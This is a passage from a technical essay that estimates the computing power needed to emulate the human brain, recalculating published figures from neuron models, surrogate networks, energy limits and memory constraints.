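Skipping zeros also changes the comparison with the one-layer network for the cell without NMDA receptors. If that network's filters are also 35 ms long, its layer takes the same 5.7 million MAC as the first layer of the deep network, so without skipping zeros it needs only 38% less arithmetic than the deep network. If both programs skip zeros, the deep network needs roughly 100 times as much arithmetic (author's calculation). The true ratio would be somewhat lower, because Beniaguev and colleagues increased the number of input spikes after removing the receptors, to keep the cell firing at the same rate.

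### What the detailed model needs

Carlsmith also lists a figure of 1e24 FLOP/s for a brain made of the detailed cell models. It comes from multiplying the surrogate's compute by about 2,000, which is how many times faster the surrogate reportedly ran. That ratio appears in a post on the forum of the AI company Numenta, titled *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* after the 2019 version of the preprint. The 2020 version says only that the surrogate was several orders of magnitude faster.

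Counting the operations directly gives a much lower figure. Beniaguev and colleagues put the number of ion channels at 12 per dendritic compartment. This is probably an overestimate, since *Simulations predict differing phase responses to excitation vs. inhibition* lists ten channel types for the same cell, two of them found only at the cell body. The count here assumes that every compartment has all 12 channels and that each channel has two gating variables. In the Hodgkin-Huxley count given earlier, a gate takes about 33 FLOP per step, including its exponentials, and a current takes about 5.

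| One compartment, one time step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 24 gating variables | 792 |
| 12 channel currents | 60 |
| Synaptic conductances and currents | 40 |
| Solving for the voltage | 8 |
| Total | 900 |

Rounding up to 1,000 leaves some room for tracking calcium. For the time step, a reasonable guide is *Metabolic Cost of Dendritic Ca2+ Action Potentials in Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, which describes a different model of the same type of cell, solved at 0.025 ms. The detailed neuron then needs:

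> 639 compartments × 1,000 FLOP × 40,000 steps per second ≈ 2.6e10 FLOP/s

For 1e11 neurons, that is 2.6e21 FLOP/s, about 400 times less than 1e24. With a step of 0.1 ms, it would be 6.4e20 FLOP/s (author's calculations).

The inputs to this estimate are rough, but they can't be wrong by enough to make the higher figure correct. A total of 1e24 FLOP/s means 1e13 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 390,000 FLOP for every compartment at every step. With 24 gates per compartment, that is over 16,000 FLOP per gate. The per-neuron figure is also about 30 times the processor capacity that Cremonesi and Schürmann's results imply for one of the largest detailed neurons in the Blue Brain circuit, and that capacity is already more than the arithmetic the simulation performs (author's calculations).

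So the detailed cell takes only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic as the network that imitates it. At a step of 0.1 ms, the cell takes about a third as much as the network. Beniaguev and colleagues say the network saves a lot of computational resources. It clearly saved them time, but it may not have saved any FLOP.

### Why running times don't give FLOP ratios

A program's running time is the number of FLOP it needs divided by the rate at which the machine completes them. To turn a ratio of running times into a ratio of FLOP, you have to know both rates:

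> FLOP ratio = running-time ratio × (rate for the detailed model ÷ rate for the network)

Using 2,000 as the FLOP ratio assumes that the two rates were equal, which is unlikely. A convolutional network multiplies large blocks of numbers, which graphics processors are designed to do. If all the input spikes are known in advance, the network can also process many milliseconds at once. A compartmental simulation has to finish each time step before starting the next, because the new voltages depend on the old ones. Each step also involves too little work to keep a graphics processor busy.

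Beniaguev and colleagues trained their networks on graphics processors, including the V100, which can reach about 1e14 FLOP/s. An ordinary processor core reaches perhaps 1e10. If they timed the surrogate on a V100 and the detailed cell on an ordinary core, the hardware alone could account for a speedup of up to 10,000 times. Given the FLOP counts above, a speedup of 2,000 times would mean that the network's hardware completed operations about 1,400 times as fast, well within that range (author's calculation).

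Part of the speedup would also disappear in a simulated brain, because each neuron's input depends on what other neurons have just done. A program therefore can't process a long stretch of one neuron's activity in advance, though it could still process many neurons together.

### How far the surrogate shrinks

A convolutional network has no memory, so at every step its first layer reprocesses the last few dozen milliseconds of all 1,278 inputs. Spieler and colleagues thought that this might be a poor match for a neuron, which could explain why the network had to be so large. They instead built a recurrent network, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, which carries forward a summary of the past. It does four things each millisecond.

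1. Each input has a trace that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades with a time constant of 5 ms.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the current values of 20 memory units, and proposes a change to each unit.
3. Each memory unit fades at its own learned rate and adds the proposed change.
4. Weighted sums of the memory units give the spike probability and the voltage.

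Spieler and colleagues trained their model on the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released. It passed an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters, while an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, needed 266,000. Much of the improvement over the convolutional network therefore came from using recurrence.

A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up neighbouring inputs on 45 virtual branches and needs only 8,104 parameters. The smallest version that Spieler and colleagues describe has 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters. Its AUC is 0.9915 and its typical voltage error is 0.66 mV, slightly better than the seven-layer network's 0.9911 and 0.71 mV.

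The table converts each surrogate into FLOP/s (author's calculations). The LSTM is assumed to have 50 hidden units, which reproduces its parameter count. The last column uses 16 input spikes per millisecond.

| Surrogate | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s, all inputs | FLOP/s, zeros skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 9 million | 0.9911 | 1.8e10 | 7.0e9 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | at least 0.991 | 5.3e8 | 2.6e7 |
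| ELM, 20 memory units | 53,000 | about 0.992 | 1.1e8 | 4.4e6 |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory units | 8,104 | about 0.992 | 1.9e7 | 4.4e6 |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.3e7 | 2.7e6 |

Skipping zeros works especially well for the ELM networks because all their input traces fade at the same rate. The program can keep one fading total for each hidden unit instead of 1,278 traces, and add the right weight to each total whenever a spike arrives. The virtual branches only add up their inputs, so their weights can be folded into the same totals. The ELM and the Branch-ELM with 20 memory units therefore need the same arithmetic even though one has more than six times as many parameters as the other, which makes parameter counts a poor guide to FLOP.

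At 2.7e6 FLOP/s per cell, 1e11 neurons would need 2.7e17 FLOP/s. For this cell, the smallest surrogate takes about twice as much compute as a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron with 0.1 ms steps, compared with about 15,000 times as much for the seven-layer network (author's calculations).

Dendrites still matter. Spieler and colleagues also fitted a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data, and its AUC was only 0.9117. That model would need about 2e4 FLOP/s with zeros skipped, less than a hundredth of what the smallest Branch-ELM needs (author's calculation). They also found that the ELM needed somewhere between 10 and 20 memory units to predict accurately, and that removing its hidden layer made its predictions much worse. So the cell's output depends on more than one voltage, but on far fewer variables than the roughly 16,000 in the detailed model.

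The smaller networks rely on some knowledge of the cell. Adjacent inputs in the data usually sit on the same dendritic branch, and the Branch-ELM becomes less accurate if its virtual branches ignore this order. To imitate a different neuron, someone would need to know where its synapses are or use the plain ELM.

### Larger networks from 2026

Newer surrogates are not always smaller. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 24 models of rat and human pyramidal cells to compare how complex the cells are. The networks are available on Hugging Face as *FCI neuron TCNs*. Each has three layers of 128 channels, and the file names suggest filters of 54 ms in the first layer and 12 ms in the other two.

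These networks have fewer layers than the 2020 network but need more arithmetic. Each file is 59 MB and stores its weights as 4-byte numbers, so each network has about 15 million weights and needs about 3e10 FLOP/s. About 97% of the weights are in the first layer, so with 16 input spikes per millisecond, skipping the zero inputs would reduce this to about 9e8 FLOP/s (author's calculations).

The AUCs range from about 0.993 to 0.998, higher than in the earlier studies, but the task was different. All 24 cells have passive dendrites and a simplified cell body, so the version of Hay's cell in this set differs from the one that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated. Its AUC of 0.997 therefore doesn't show that three layers would have been enough for the original.

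Aizenbud and colleagues also measured complexity in another way. Instead of asking how large a network must be to reach a given accuracy, they kept the network's depth and width fixed and compared the errors. Their index is:

> FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The index is 0 at an AUC of 0.999 and 1 at an AUC of 0.9. The rat cells scored between 0.19 and 0.25, and the human cells between 0.31 and 0.43. An average human cell had about twice the error of an average rat cell, measured as 1 − AUC (author's calculation). This is some evidence that human neurons are harder to imitate, and that a surrogate fitted to a rat cell may be too small for a human one. The index has no unit of work, so it doesn't measure how much more compute the human cells would need.

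### What a surrogate's size measures

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested that a surrogate's size could serve as an index of the neuron's computational power. They also called it an upper bound, because training might have missed a smaller network that worked as well, and they had tried only two kinds of architecture. Later work supports this. A later network imitated the same neuron, on the same data and slightly more accurately, with 1,400 times less arithmetic, or 2,600 times less if both programs skip zeros (author's calculation). There is no reason to think that the smallest network so far is the smallest possible.

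The bound also applies only at the accuracy required. For the cell without NMDA receptors, one layer was enough for an AUC of 0.9913, but Beniaguev and colleagues reached 0.9959 with four layers of 64 channels. Spieler and colleagues used a standard of 0.991, which is roughly the score of the 2020 network. Nobody has shown that a brain built from such surrogates would work at that accuracy or fail at a lower one. The test inputs were also random spikes, and a surrogate that does well on those may do worse if real inputs arrive in patterns that were rare in the training data.

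The bound also applies to imitating a model of a neuron, which may leave out things that matter in a living cell. If it does, a surrogate could match the model perfectly and still need extra arithmetic to match the neuron. None of the counts above includes learning.

A large surrogate also doesn't show that a neuron can do whatever a network of that size can do. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it may require one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the neuron's abilities more directly by teaching a layer 5 cell a task that a seven-layer network can perform, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be much stronger evidence of computational power than the size of a fitted network. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it.

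The relevant figure for emulating the voltages and channels inside the cell is still the compartmental model's 2.6e10 FLOP/s, or a lower one if its equations can be solved more efficiently.

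## How published reviews and roadmaps reached whole-brain totals

Multiplying a per-neuron figure by the number of neurons gives a whole-brain total, but published totals range from 1e13 FLOP/s to more than 1e25. Much of that range comes from differences in how much biological detail the estimates include. Some comes from different assumptions about how often each synapse or compartment needs updating, and arithmetic errors account for a few factors of ten.

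### Kurzweil's multiplier for dendrites

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* contains an early total with an explicit allowance for dendrites. As Carlsmith reports the calculation, Kurzweil gave each of 1e11 neurons 1,000 connections and assumed that a connection takes 5 ms to reset, so it can act 200 times a second:

> 1e14 connections × 200 per second ≈ 1e16 synaptic events per second
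>
> 1e16 events per second × 1e3 calculations per event = 1e19 calculations per second

The factor of 1,000 allows for nonlinear interactions between inputs in the dendrites. Kurzweil offered 1e19 as an upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to capture an individual personality. His estimates for reproducing what brain regions do were much lower. One, from a model of sound localisation by Lloyd Watts and colleagues, was 1e14. Another started from a University of Texas simulation that needed 1e8 calculations per second for 1e4 cerebellar neurons, which is 1e4 per neuron, or 1e15 for the brain.

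Kurzweil's multiplier applies to one calculation per synaptic event, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's factor of 1,000 to 10,000 for adding compartments applies to a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron. Multiplying the compute for a brain of Hodgkin-Huxley neurons by 1,000 gives 1.2e20 FLOP/s, 12 times Kurzweil's total (author's calculation).

The weak point in Kurzweil's calculation is the firing rate. A reset time of 5 ms sets the maximum rate at which a connection can operate, but most connections are idle most of the time. At average rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, the same 1,000 calculations per event give only 1e16 to 1e17 calculations per second (author's calculation).

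One could instead read the 5 ms as a time step at which the program updates every connection, active or not. The total of 1e19 would then be correct, but it works out to 1e8 calculations per second for each neuron. The model with 1,000 dendritic subunits described earlier needs 1.2e7 FLOP/s even when it updates every input each millisecond, so Kurzweil's figure per neuron is about eight times as high (author's calculation).

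### Four levels of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom applied the general formula (entities × FLOP per entity × time steps per second) to most of their eleven levels of detail. Levels 3 to 6 range from groups of neurons to the chemistry inside each neuron. The last column shows the results of repeating the multiplication (author's calculations).

| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity | Steps per second | Published FLOP/s | Recalculated FLOP/s |
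|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | 1e13 connections | 1 | 1e2 | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1e3 | 1e18 | 1e19 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 1e15 compartments | 1e3 per ms | 1e4 | 1e22 | 1e21 |
| 6. Metabolome | 1e18 concentrations | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e25 | 1e25 |

Level 3 simulates the average activity of 1e8 populations of about 1,000 neurons each, instead of individual neurons, and updates the connections between populations every 10 ms. Level 4 simulates every neuron as a spiking unit and every synapse as a connection. Level 5 divides the neurons into compartments with ion channels. Level 6 adds the concentrations of about 100 metabolites, the small molecules involved in a cell's chemistry, in each of 1e16 compartments.

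Carlsmith noticed the slip at level 4. Getting 1e18 would take either 1e14 connections or 1 FLOP per connection, and it is unclear which input is wrong. At level 5, the 1e3 FLOP figure covers a whole millisecond, so it should be multiplied by the 1,000 milliseconds in a second, for a total of 1e21. Sandberg and Bostrom apparently multiplied by the 1e4 time steps instead, as if each 0.1 ms step took a full millisecond's worth of arithmetic. Multiplying 1e16 state variables by 1e3 FLOP per millisecond would also give 1e22, but in the roadmap, the 1e3 FLOP covers a compartment with all its variables.

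The two errors are in opposite directions, so together they exaggerate the difference between the levels. Going from a spiking network to compartments multiplies the compute by 10,000 in the published totals, but by only 100 in the recalculated ones.

Even the recalculated figure for level 4 assumes that all 1e15 connections are updated every millisecond. With event-driven synapses, 10 FLOP per event at 1 Hz comes to 1e16 FLOP/s, and 1e11 Izhikevich neurons add 1.3e15, for a total of about 1.1e16. This is roughly 900 times lower than the recalculated figure (author's calculation), so the counting method affects the total far more than the slip does.

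The multiplication at level 6 is correct, but the 1e3 FLOP per concentration looks like it was carried over from level 5, where it covered a compartment's full set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations for a millisecond. A Hodgkin-Huxley step takes 120 FLOP for four variables, or 30 each. At 30 FLOP per concentration per step, level 6 would need 3e23 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of the published total (author's calculation). Many chemical processes in synapses also take seconds, so a program might be able to use longer steps for some of them.

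None of these totals includes a body or surroundings for the emulated brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual environment would need several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which they considered a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs. That is true from level 4 upwards, but at level 3 the environment could need nearly as much compute as the brain.

### One model with two totals

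The roadmap lists nearly the same compartmental brain again in the last row of an appendix of estimates of the brain's capacity. This brain has 1e11 neurons with 1e4 compartments each, and every compartment runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at 1,200 FLOP. The printed total is 1.2e18 FLOP/s, but it should be 1.2e21, because Sandberg and Bostrom treated Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as a figure per second. A reader could therefore take either 1.2e18 or 1e22 FLOP/s as the compute needed for a compartmental brain, and these differ by a factor of about 8,000 (author's calculations).

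The memory figure in that row is wrong too. Each compartment has 4 variables and 10 parameters of one byte each, or 112 bits, so 1e15 compartments need 1.12e17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes. The printed figure is 1.12e28 bits, which is too high by a factor of 1e11, the number of neurons, presumably because the calculation multiplied by that number twice. The corrected figure is close to the 10,000 terabytes that the roadmap gives for level 5 in its main table of storage demands (author's calculations).

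Sandberg and Bostrom presented all these numbers as debatable order-of-magnitude estimates. They did not think exact figures were necessary, because a tenfold difference shifts their forecast dates by only about five years.

Later reviews sometimes list different figures for the same estimate. For Thagard's 2002 estimate, which counts proteins as processors, Sandberg and Bostrom list 1e23 and Carlsmith lists 1e21. For Tuszynski's 2006 estimate, which is based on microtubules (structures inside cells), Sandberg and Bostrom list 1e28 and Carlsmith lists 1e21.

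Carlsmith also reports an estimate of 1e18 FLOP/s by Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, for a very detailed simulation of the brain. That works out to 1e7 FLOP/s per neuron, enough for about eight Hodgkin-Huxley compartments (author's calculation). This seems too low for neurons with hundreds or thousands of compartments, unless most of the brain's neurons are much simpler.

### From a ReLU to a deep network

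Carlsmith estimated the compute for firing decisions with a series of neuron models, multiplying each model's per-neuron compute by 1e11 neurons. The per-neuron figures are derived in the preceding sections.

| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Time step | Published total, FLOP/s | Unrounded total, FLOP/s (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 1e15 | 1.3e15 |
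| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1e17 | 1.2e17 |
| Beniaguev network | 1e7 | 1 ms | 1e21 | 1.8e21 |

The unrounded total for the last row counts each multiply-accumulate as two FLOP. The question marks in Carlsmith's fifth row indicate that the 1e24 figure for the detailed cell model is doubtful.

The ladder has a gap between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s. In 2020, anyone choosing an upper limit from it had to pick either a neuron model with no dendrites or a very large network that reproduced a whole neuron, dendrites included. Several of the models described earlier fall in this gap. A brain of neurons with 1,000 simple subunits each would need 1.2e18 FLOP/s, and one made of the smallest Branch-ELM networks would need 2.7e17 FLOP/s (author's calculations).

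Carlsmith's range for firing decisions is 1e13 to 1e17, with the ReLU at the low end and the Hodgkin-Huxley model at the high end. He treats the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default. The low end allows for the possibility that simpler operations or longer time steps are enough. His best guess was that the high end would be "overkill" for capturing what matters to the brain's tasks.

### Why Hodgkin-Huxley became the high end

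The case for modeling neurons in no more detail than Hodgkin-Huxley rests largely on how well simpler models predict what neurons do. In a 2003 study by Poirazi and colleagues, a two-layer network whose first layer represented dendritic subunits explained 94% of the variance in the output of a detailed pyramidal cell model, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) predicted the voltage of another detailed cell model with over 90% accuracy using one nonlinear function for the whole dendritic tree. For real pyramidal neurons in a dish, the simplified models that Naud and Gerstner reviewed in 2012 predicted 60% to 82% of the spikes that any model could be expected to.

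Carlsmith gave several reasons for caution about these results. Many of the experiments injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. Others tested a simple model against a detailed one that may be wrong. Nobody can yet record all the inputs to a living neuron's dendrites, so it is hard to know whether the test inputs were realistic. It is also unclear how accurate a neuron model needs to be. Carlsmith compares this problem to a model of human conversation that predicts volume, common sounds and turn-taking quite well but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

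A few circuits allow a better test because their function is known. In crabs and related animals, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles, and single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce those rhythms well. Very different channel and synapse settings give similar rhythms, so a model doesn't have to match one exact set of values. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biophysics also helps it move smoothly between modes of operation, and that most models fail to capture these transitions.

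Artificial neural networks perform complex tasks with very simple units, and engineers can often replace one nonlinear function with another without much loss. This is also some evidence that a biological neuron may only need to pass its inputs through a nonlinear function, and that which one may matter little. Paul Christiano added that he could not think of a computation that would benefit from using the Hodgkin-Huxley model as a building block instead of simpler units.

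Some experts also argued that what a neuron does must be simple because it receives and sends so little information. Carlsmith roughly estimated that a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. He was unsure how to turn this into a limit on FLOP, since a short input can require a huge amount of computation. For example, factoring one number of about 800 bits took around 900 years of processor-core time.

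A single-compartment model is an odd choice for a high-end estimate, because the main uncertainty about the cell lies in its dendrites. The estimate makes more sense as a general compute allowance for each neuron. The 1.2e6 FLOP/s needed to run one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment would also be enough to update about 100 dendritic subunits every millisecond at 11 FLOP each. Running the smallest Branch-ELM for each of the 16 billion cortical neurons would take about 4e16 FLOP/s, which also fits within 1e17 (author's calculations). The Branch-ELM result came out three years after Carlsmith's report, and it makes his high end look more reasonable than the Beniaguev network did at the time.

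### Adding synapses, learning and other signals

Firing decisions are only one part of the total. Carlsmith adds the other parts as follows.

| Component | Low, FLOP/s | High, FLOP/s | What the high figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 1e13 | 1e17 | 100 FLOP per synaptic event |
| Firing decisions | 1e13 | 1e17 | A Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron |
| Learning | below 1e13 | 1e17 | A further 100 FLOP per synaptic event |
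| Other signals | little | little | Hormone-like chemicals, glial cells and others |

The sum is 3e13 to 3e17, but Carlsmith left the total at 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter. The ranges match closely because Carlsmith started from 1 FLOP per synaptic event and then checked how much an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover, so the match doesn't show that three separate lines of evidence agree.

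He considered learning one of the largest uncertainties. Learning could require very little compute if the changes are rare enough. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many of the synapses, disappear over two weeks and a similar number form. If 5% of 1e15 human synapses turned over every two weeks, the brain would replace about 4e7 of them per second. At a million FLOP per replacement, this would add only 4e13 FLOP/s (author's calculation).

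Changes in the strength of existing synapses probably happen much more often. Gradient descent, the standard method for training artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute of running the network, because the backward pass that calculates the corrections takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories are less likely to overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimated that this takes 2 to 30 times the compute of a model with one number per synapse. A budget of 100 FLOP per event would be enough for this model if the baseline is low.

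Energy use is also weak evidence that learning increases the compute estimate by only a small factor. More than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling between neurons, so if FLOP were proportional to energy use, learning could at most double the FLOP needed for signalling alone. But a process can use very little energy and still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

Carlsmith looked at how fast, how precise and how common the remaining signals are, and whether they affect what the brain can do. Neuropeptides, for example, are signalling molecules that spread slowly to whole groups of cells, and releasing one packet of them may take about 400 spikes. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons. Even if each glial cell involved in signalling needed as much compute as a neuron, including them would less than double the total.

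Electrical synapses fit this argument less well. They pass current directly between cells, and Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, suggested treating them as connections that update at every time step. With just one electrical synapse per neuron and a 1 ms time step, they would need 1e14 updates per second, the same number that 1e14 chemical synapses would need if each received one spike per second (author's calculation). Carlsmith left them out mainly because neuroscientists tend to regard their role as minor.

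### Checks from vision and energy

Carlsmith's overall judgement also draws on methods that do not involve a neuron model. One starts from an image-recognition network, EfficientNet-B2, that labels photographs about as accurately as people do. Running it ten times a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise images, takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then assumed that full human ability would take 100 times more, and that the task occupies 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons:

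> 1e10 × 100 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 to 0.1) = 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s

Other choices gave totals from 1e13 to 3e17. Carlsmith called the inputs "very made-up" and doubted that the share of the visual cortex that does image recognition is even well defined. He took the result only as weak evidence that the range from neuron models is not far too low.

One upper limit is based on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. If every useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to replace it, then 7e21 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks. Physicists Carlsmith consulted found both assumptions plausible, though neither follows from Landauer's principle.

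The brain is probably far from that limit, since sending a single spike uses 1e10 to 1e11 times kT. ATP, the brain's chemical fuel, gives another limit. The brain uses at most about 2e20 molecules of ATP per second, and Christiano was very confident that doing as much useful computation as one FLOP takes at least ten of them, which would put the requirement below 2e19 FLOP/s. A brain that needed the 1.8e21 FLOP/s of the Beniaguev network would have to get about nine FLOP from each molecule, about 90 times more than Christiano thought possible (author's calculation).

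These limits apply to matching the brain's abilities, not to simulating its parts, which can take far more computation than the parts perform. Carlsmith's example is the V100 graphics processor, which has about 2e10 transistors that switch up to 1e9 times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might budget one FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2e19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it can do. Counting neurons and synapses could overshoot in the same way. For example, recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons.

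### Carlsmith's credences

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 1e21 is required at under 10%. The 1e15 figure is the midpoint of the range from 1e13 to 1e17 on a logarithmic scale, and also his total for the Izhikevich model. The 1e21 figure reflects the energy arguments and his view that the reasons for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones.

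The two statements are compatible with a wide range of views, since they allow almost half of the probability to lie above 1e15. They are also the judgement of one person, Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy. He spoke to more than 30 experts but did not try to make the group representative, and he suspected that the selection favoured people who expect lower requirements.

### When memory runs out before arithmetic

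In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected raw computing power to be one of the main obstacles to running a brain in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues now see memory capacity and the links between processors as tighter limits than computing power. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of their report, they estimate that a human-scale simulation would need about 1e19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and that a mouse brain would need 5e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes.

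Dividing by the number of neurons gives about 1.2e8 FLOP/s per neuron for a human and 0.7e8 to 1.4e8 for a mouse. That is enough to simulate about 100 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, or 10,000 synapses updated every millisecond at 10 FLOP each, which is the assumption behind the recalculated level 4 of the 2008 roadmap (author's calculations). Their minimum standard for an emulation is less demanding. It requires nearly all neurons, an accurate map of the synapses and different types of cell, but allows point neurons as long as the model runs at the timescale of spikes. A ReLU updated every 10 ms, the low end of Carlsmith's range, would presumably not meet this standard.

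Memory is the tighter limit for some neuron models but not others. The table shows how many V100s a whole brain would need for each resource (author's calculations). The calculations are for the version with 32 gigabytes of memory, which can move about 9e11 bytes per second.

| Resource | Izhikevich point neurons | Neurons with 10,000 compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 33 | 12 million |
| Memory capacity | 31,000 to 94,000 | 310,000 |
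| Memory traffic | 39,000 | 110 million |

The point-neuron column is based on 1e15 synaptic events per second, each requiring 2 FLOP and 32 bytes of traffic, and on Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The other column is based on 1.2e21 FLOP/s, the 2008 roadmap's figure of 10,000 terabytes of memory for level 5, and the assumption that the program reads every variable once per 0.1 ms step.

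For point neurons, a machine large enough to store the synapses would have about a thousand times the arithmetic capacity the model needs. With 10,000 compartments per neuron, arithmetic requires about 40 times as many processors as storage does. Memory traffic still requires the most processors, but a program could reduce that traffic a lot by keeping a neuron's variables in fast on-chip memory for several steps.

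At 1e19 FLOP/s, the human-scale figure from 2025, the arithmetic would require 100,000 V100s and the storage would require 31,000 to 94,000. These counts are close enough that traffic and communication could easily determine which machine is needed. None of the counts includes the links between processors.

The level of detail that neuron models need is a central unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They say the importance of electrical synapses, specific proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators is still poorly understood. They propose to find out which details a faithful model needs by collecting data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. They consider the shortage of such data a more fundamental limit than hardware. If full compartmental models were needed, the human-scale total would rise from 1e19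 to about 1e21 FLOP/s.

### Brain totals as units in 2026

Two papers from 2026 use a brain total as a unit for measuring other things. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 1e16 FLOP/s to express the world's computing capacity in "brain-equivalents". It attributes a range of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s to the literature, including the 2008 roadmap, but only one of the roadmap's totals, 1e15 for the population model, falls within that range. The paper treats its unit as a convention and does not claim that 1e16 FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind.

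It also makes a unit error like the roadmap's. It gives each synapse about 4.7 distinguishable states, citing a 2015 study by Bartol and colleagues, but Carlsmith reports that study's figure as 4.7 bits, which corresponds to about 26 states (author's calculation). The error affects the estimate of how much a synapse can store but not the FLOP/s estimate.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s as its benchmark for how many digital minds a given amount of hardware could run. The same computers would support ten times as many brains under this benchmark as under the other paper's.

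## Which modelling choices produce the spread

A brain of 1e11 Izhikevich neurons with a 1 ms time step is a convenient reference case because its total lies near the middle of Carlsmith's range. Each neuron needs 1.3e4 FLOP/s. Suppose each neuron also has 10,000 synapses, each synapse receives a spike once every ten seconds, and each spike takes 1 FLOP to process. The synapses then add 1e3 FLOP/s per neuron, and the whole brain needs 1.4e15 FLOP/s. The table changes one choice at a time (author's calculations).

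| Choice changed | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP/s | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference case) | 1.4e4 | 1.4e15 | 1 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, with the 0.1 ms step they need | 1.2e6 | 1.2e17 | 86 |
| Izhikevich equations with a 0.1 ms step | 1.3e5 | 1.3e16 | 9 |
| 5 compartments | 6.6e4 | 6.6e15 | 5 |
| 1,000 compartments | 1.3e7 | 1.3e18 | 930 |
| 10,000 compartments | 1.3e8 | 1.3e19 | 9,300 |
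| Synapses updated every 1 ms | 1.0e7 | 1.0e18 | 720 |
| 100 FLOP per synaptic event | 1.1e5 | 1.1e16 | 8 |
| Firing rate of 1 Hz | 2.3e4 | 2.3e15 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 synapses per neuron | 1.3e4 | 1.3e15 | 0.94 |
| 86 billion neurons | 1.4e4 | 1.2e15 | 0.86 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM surrogate | 2.7e6 | 2.7e17 | 190 |
| Seven-layer surrogate | 2e10 | 2e21 | 1.4 million |

The compartment rows give every compartment its own Izhikevich equations and ignore the currents between compartments.

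Uncertainty about the number of neurons and synapses has little effect on the total. Using 86 billion neurons lowers it by 14%, and using a tenth as many synapses lowers it by 6%, because synapses account for just a fourteenth of the compute in the reference case. The choice of surrogate matters far more. The two surrogates in the table imitate the same cell about equally well, but one needs 7,400 times as much compute as the other, a much bigger gap than the one between the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

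### Which factors multiply and which double-count

The factors in the table can't simply be multiplied together. For the models that use equations, the compute for one neuron is a sum of two products:

> FLOP/s per neuron = (compartments × FLOP per step × steps per second) + (synapses × FLOP per update × updates per second)

When two modelling choices change factors in the same product, their effects multiply. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations take 92 times as much compute as Izhikevich's, so using them in each of 1,000 compartments takes 92,000 times as much as a single-compartment Izhikevich model, or 1.2e9 FLOP/s per neuron. The number of neurons multiplies the whole sum.

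When two changes affect different products, their effects add. A neuron model with 1,000 compartments and synapses that update every millisecond takes 1.3e7 + 1.0e7 = 2.3e7 FLOP/s. Multiplying the table's factors of 930 and 720 would give 9.3e9 FLOP/s, which is 400 times too high. Multiplying can also give too low a figure. Raising the firing rate to 1 Hz increases the total by a factor of 1.6, and allowing 100 FLOP per event increases it by a factor of 8, so multiplying would give a factor of 13 for both. The true factor is 72, because both changes enlarge the synaptic product, which was a small part of the reference case (author's calculations).

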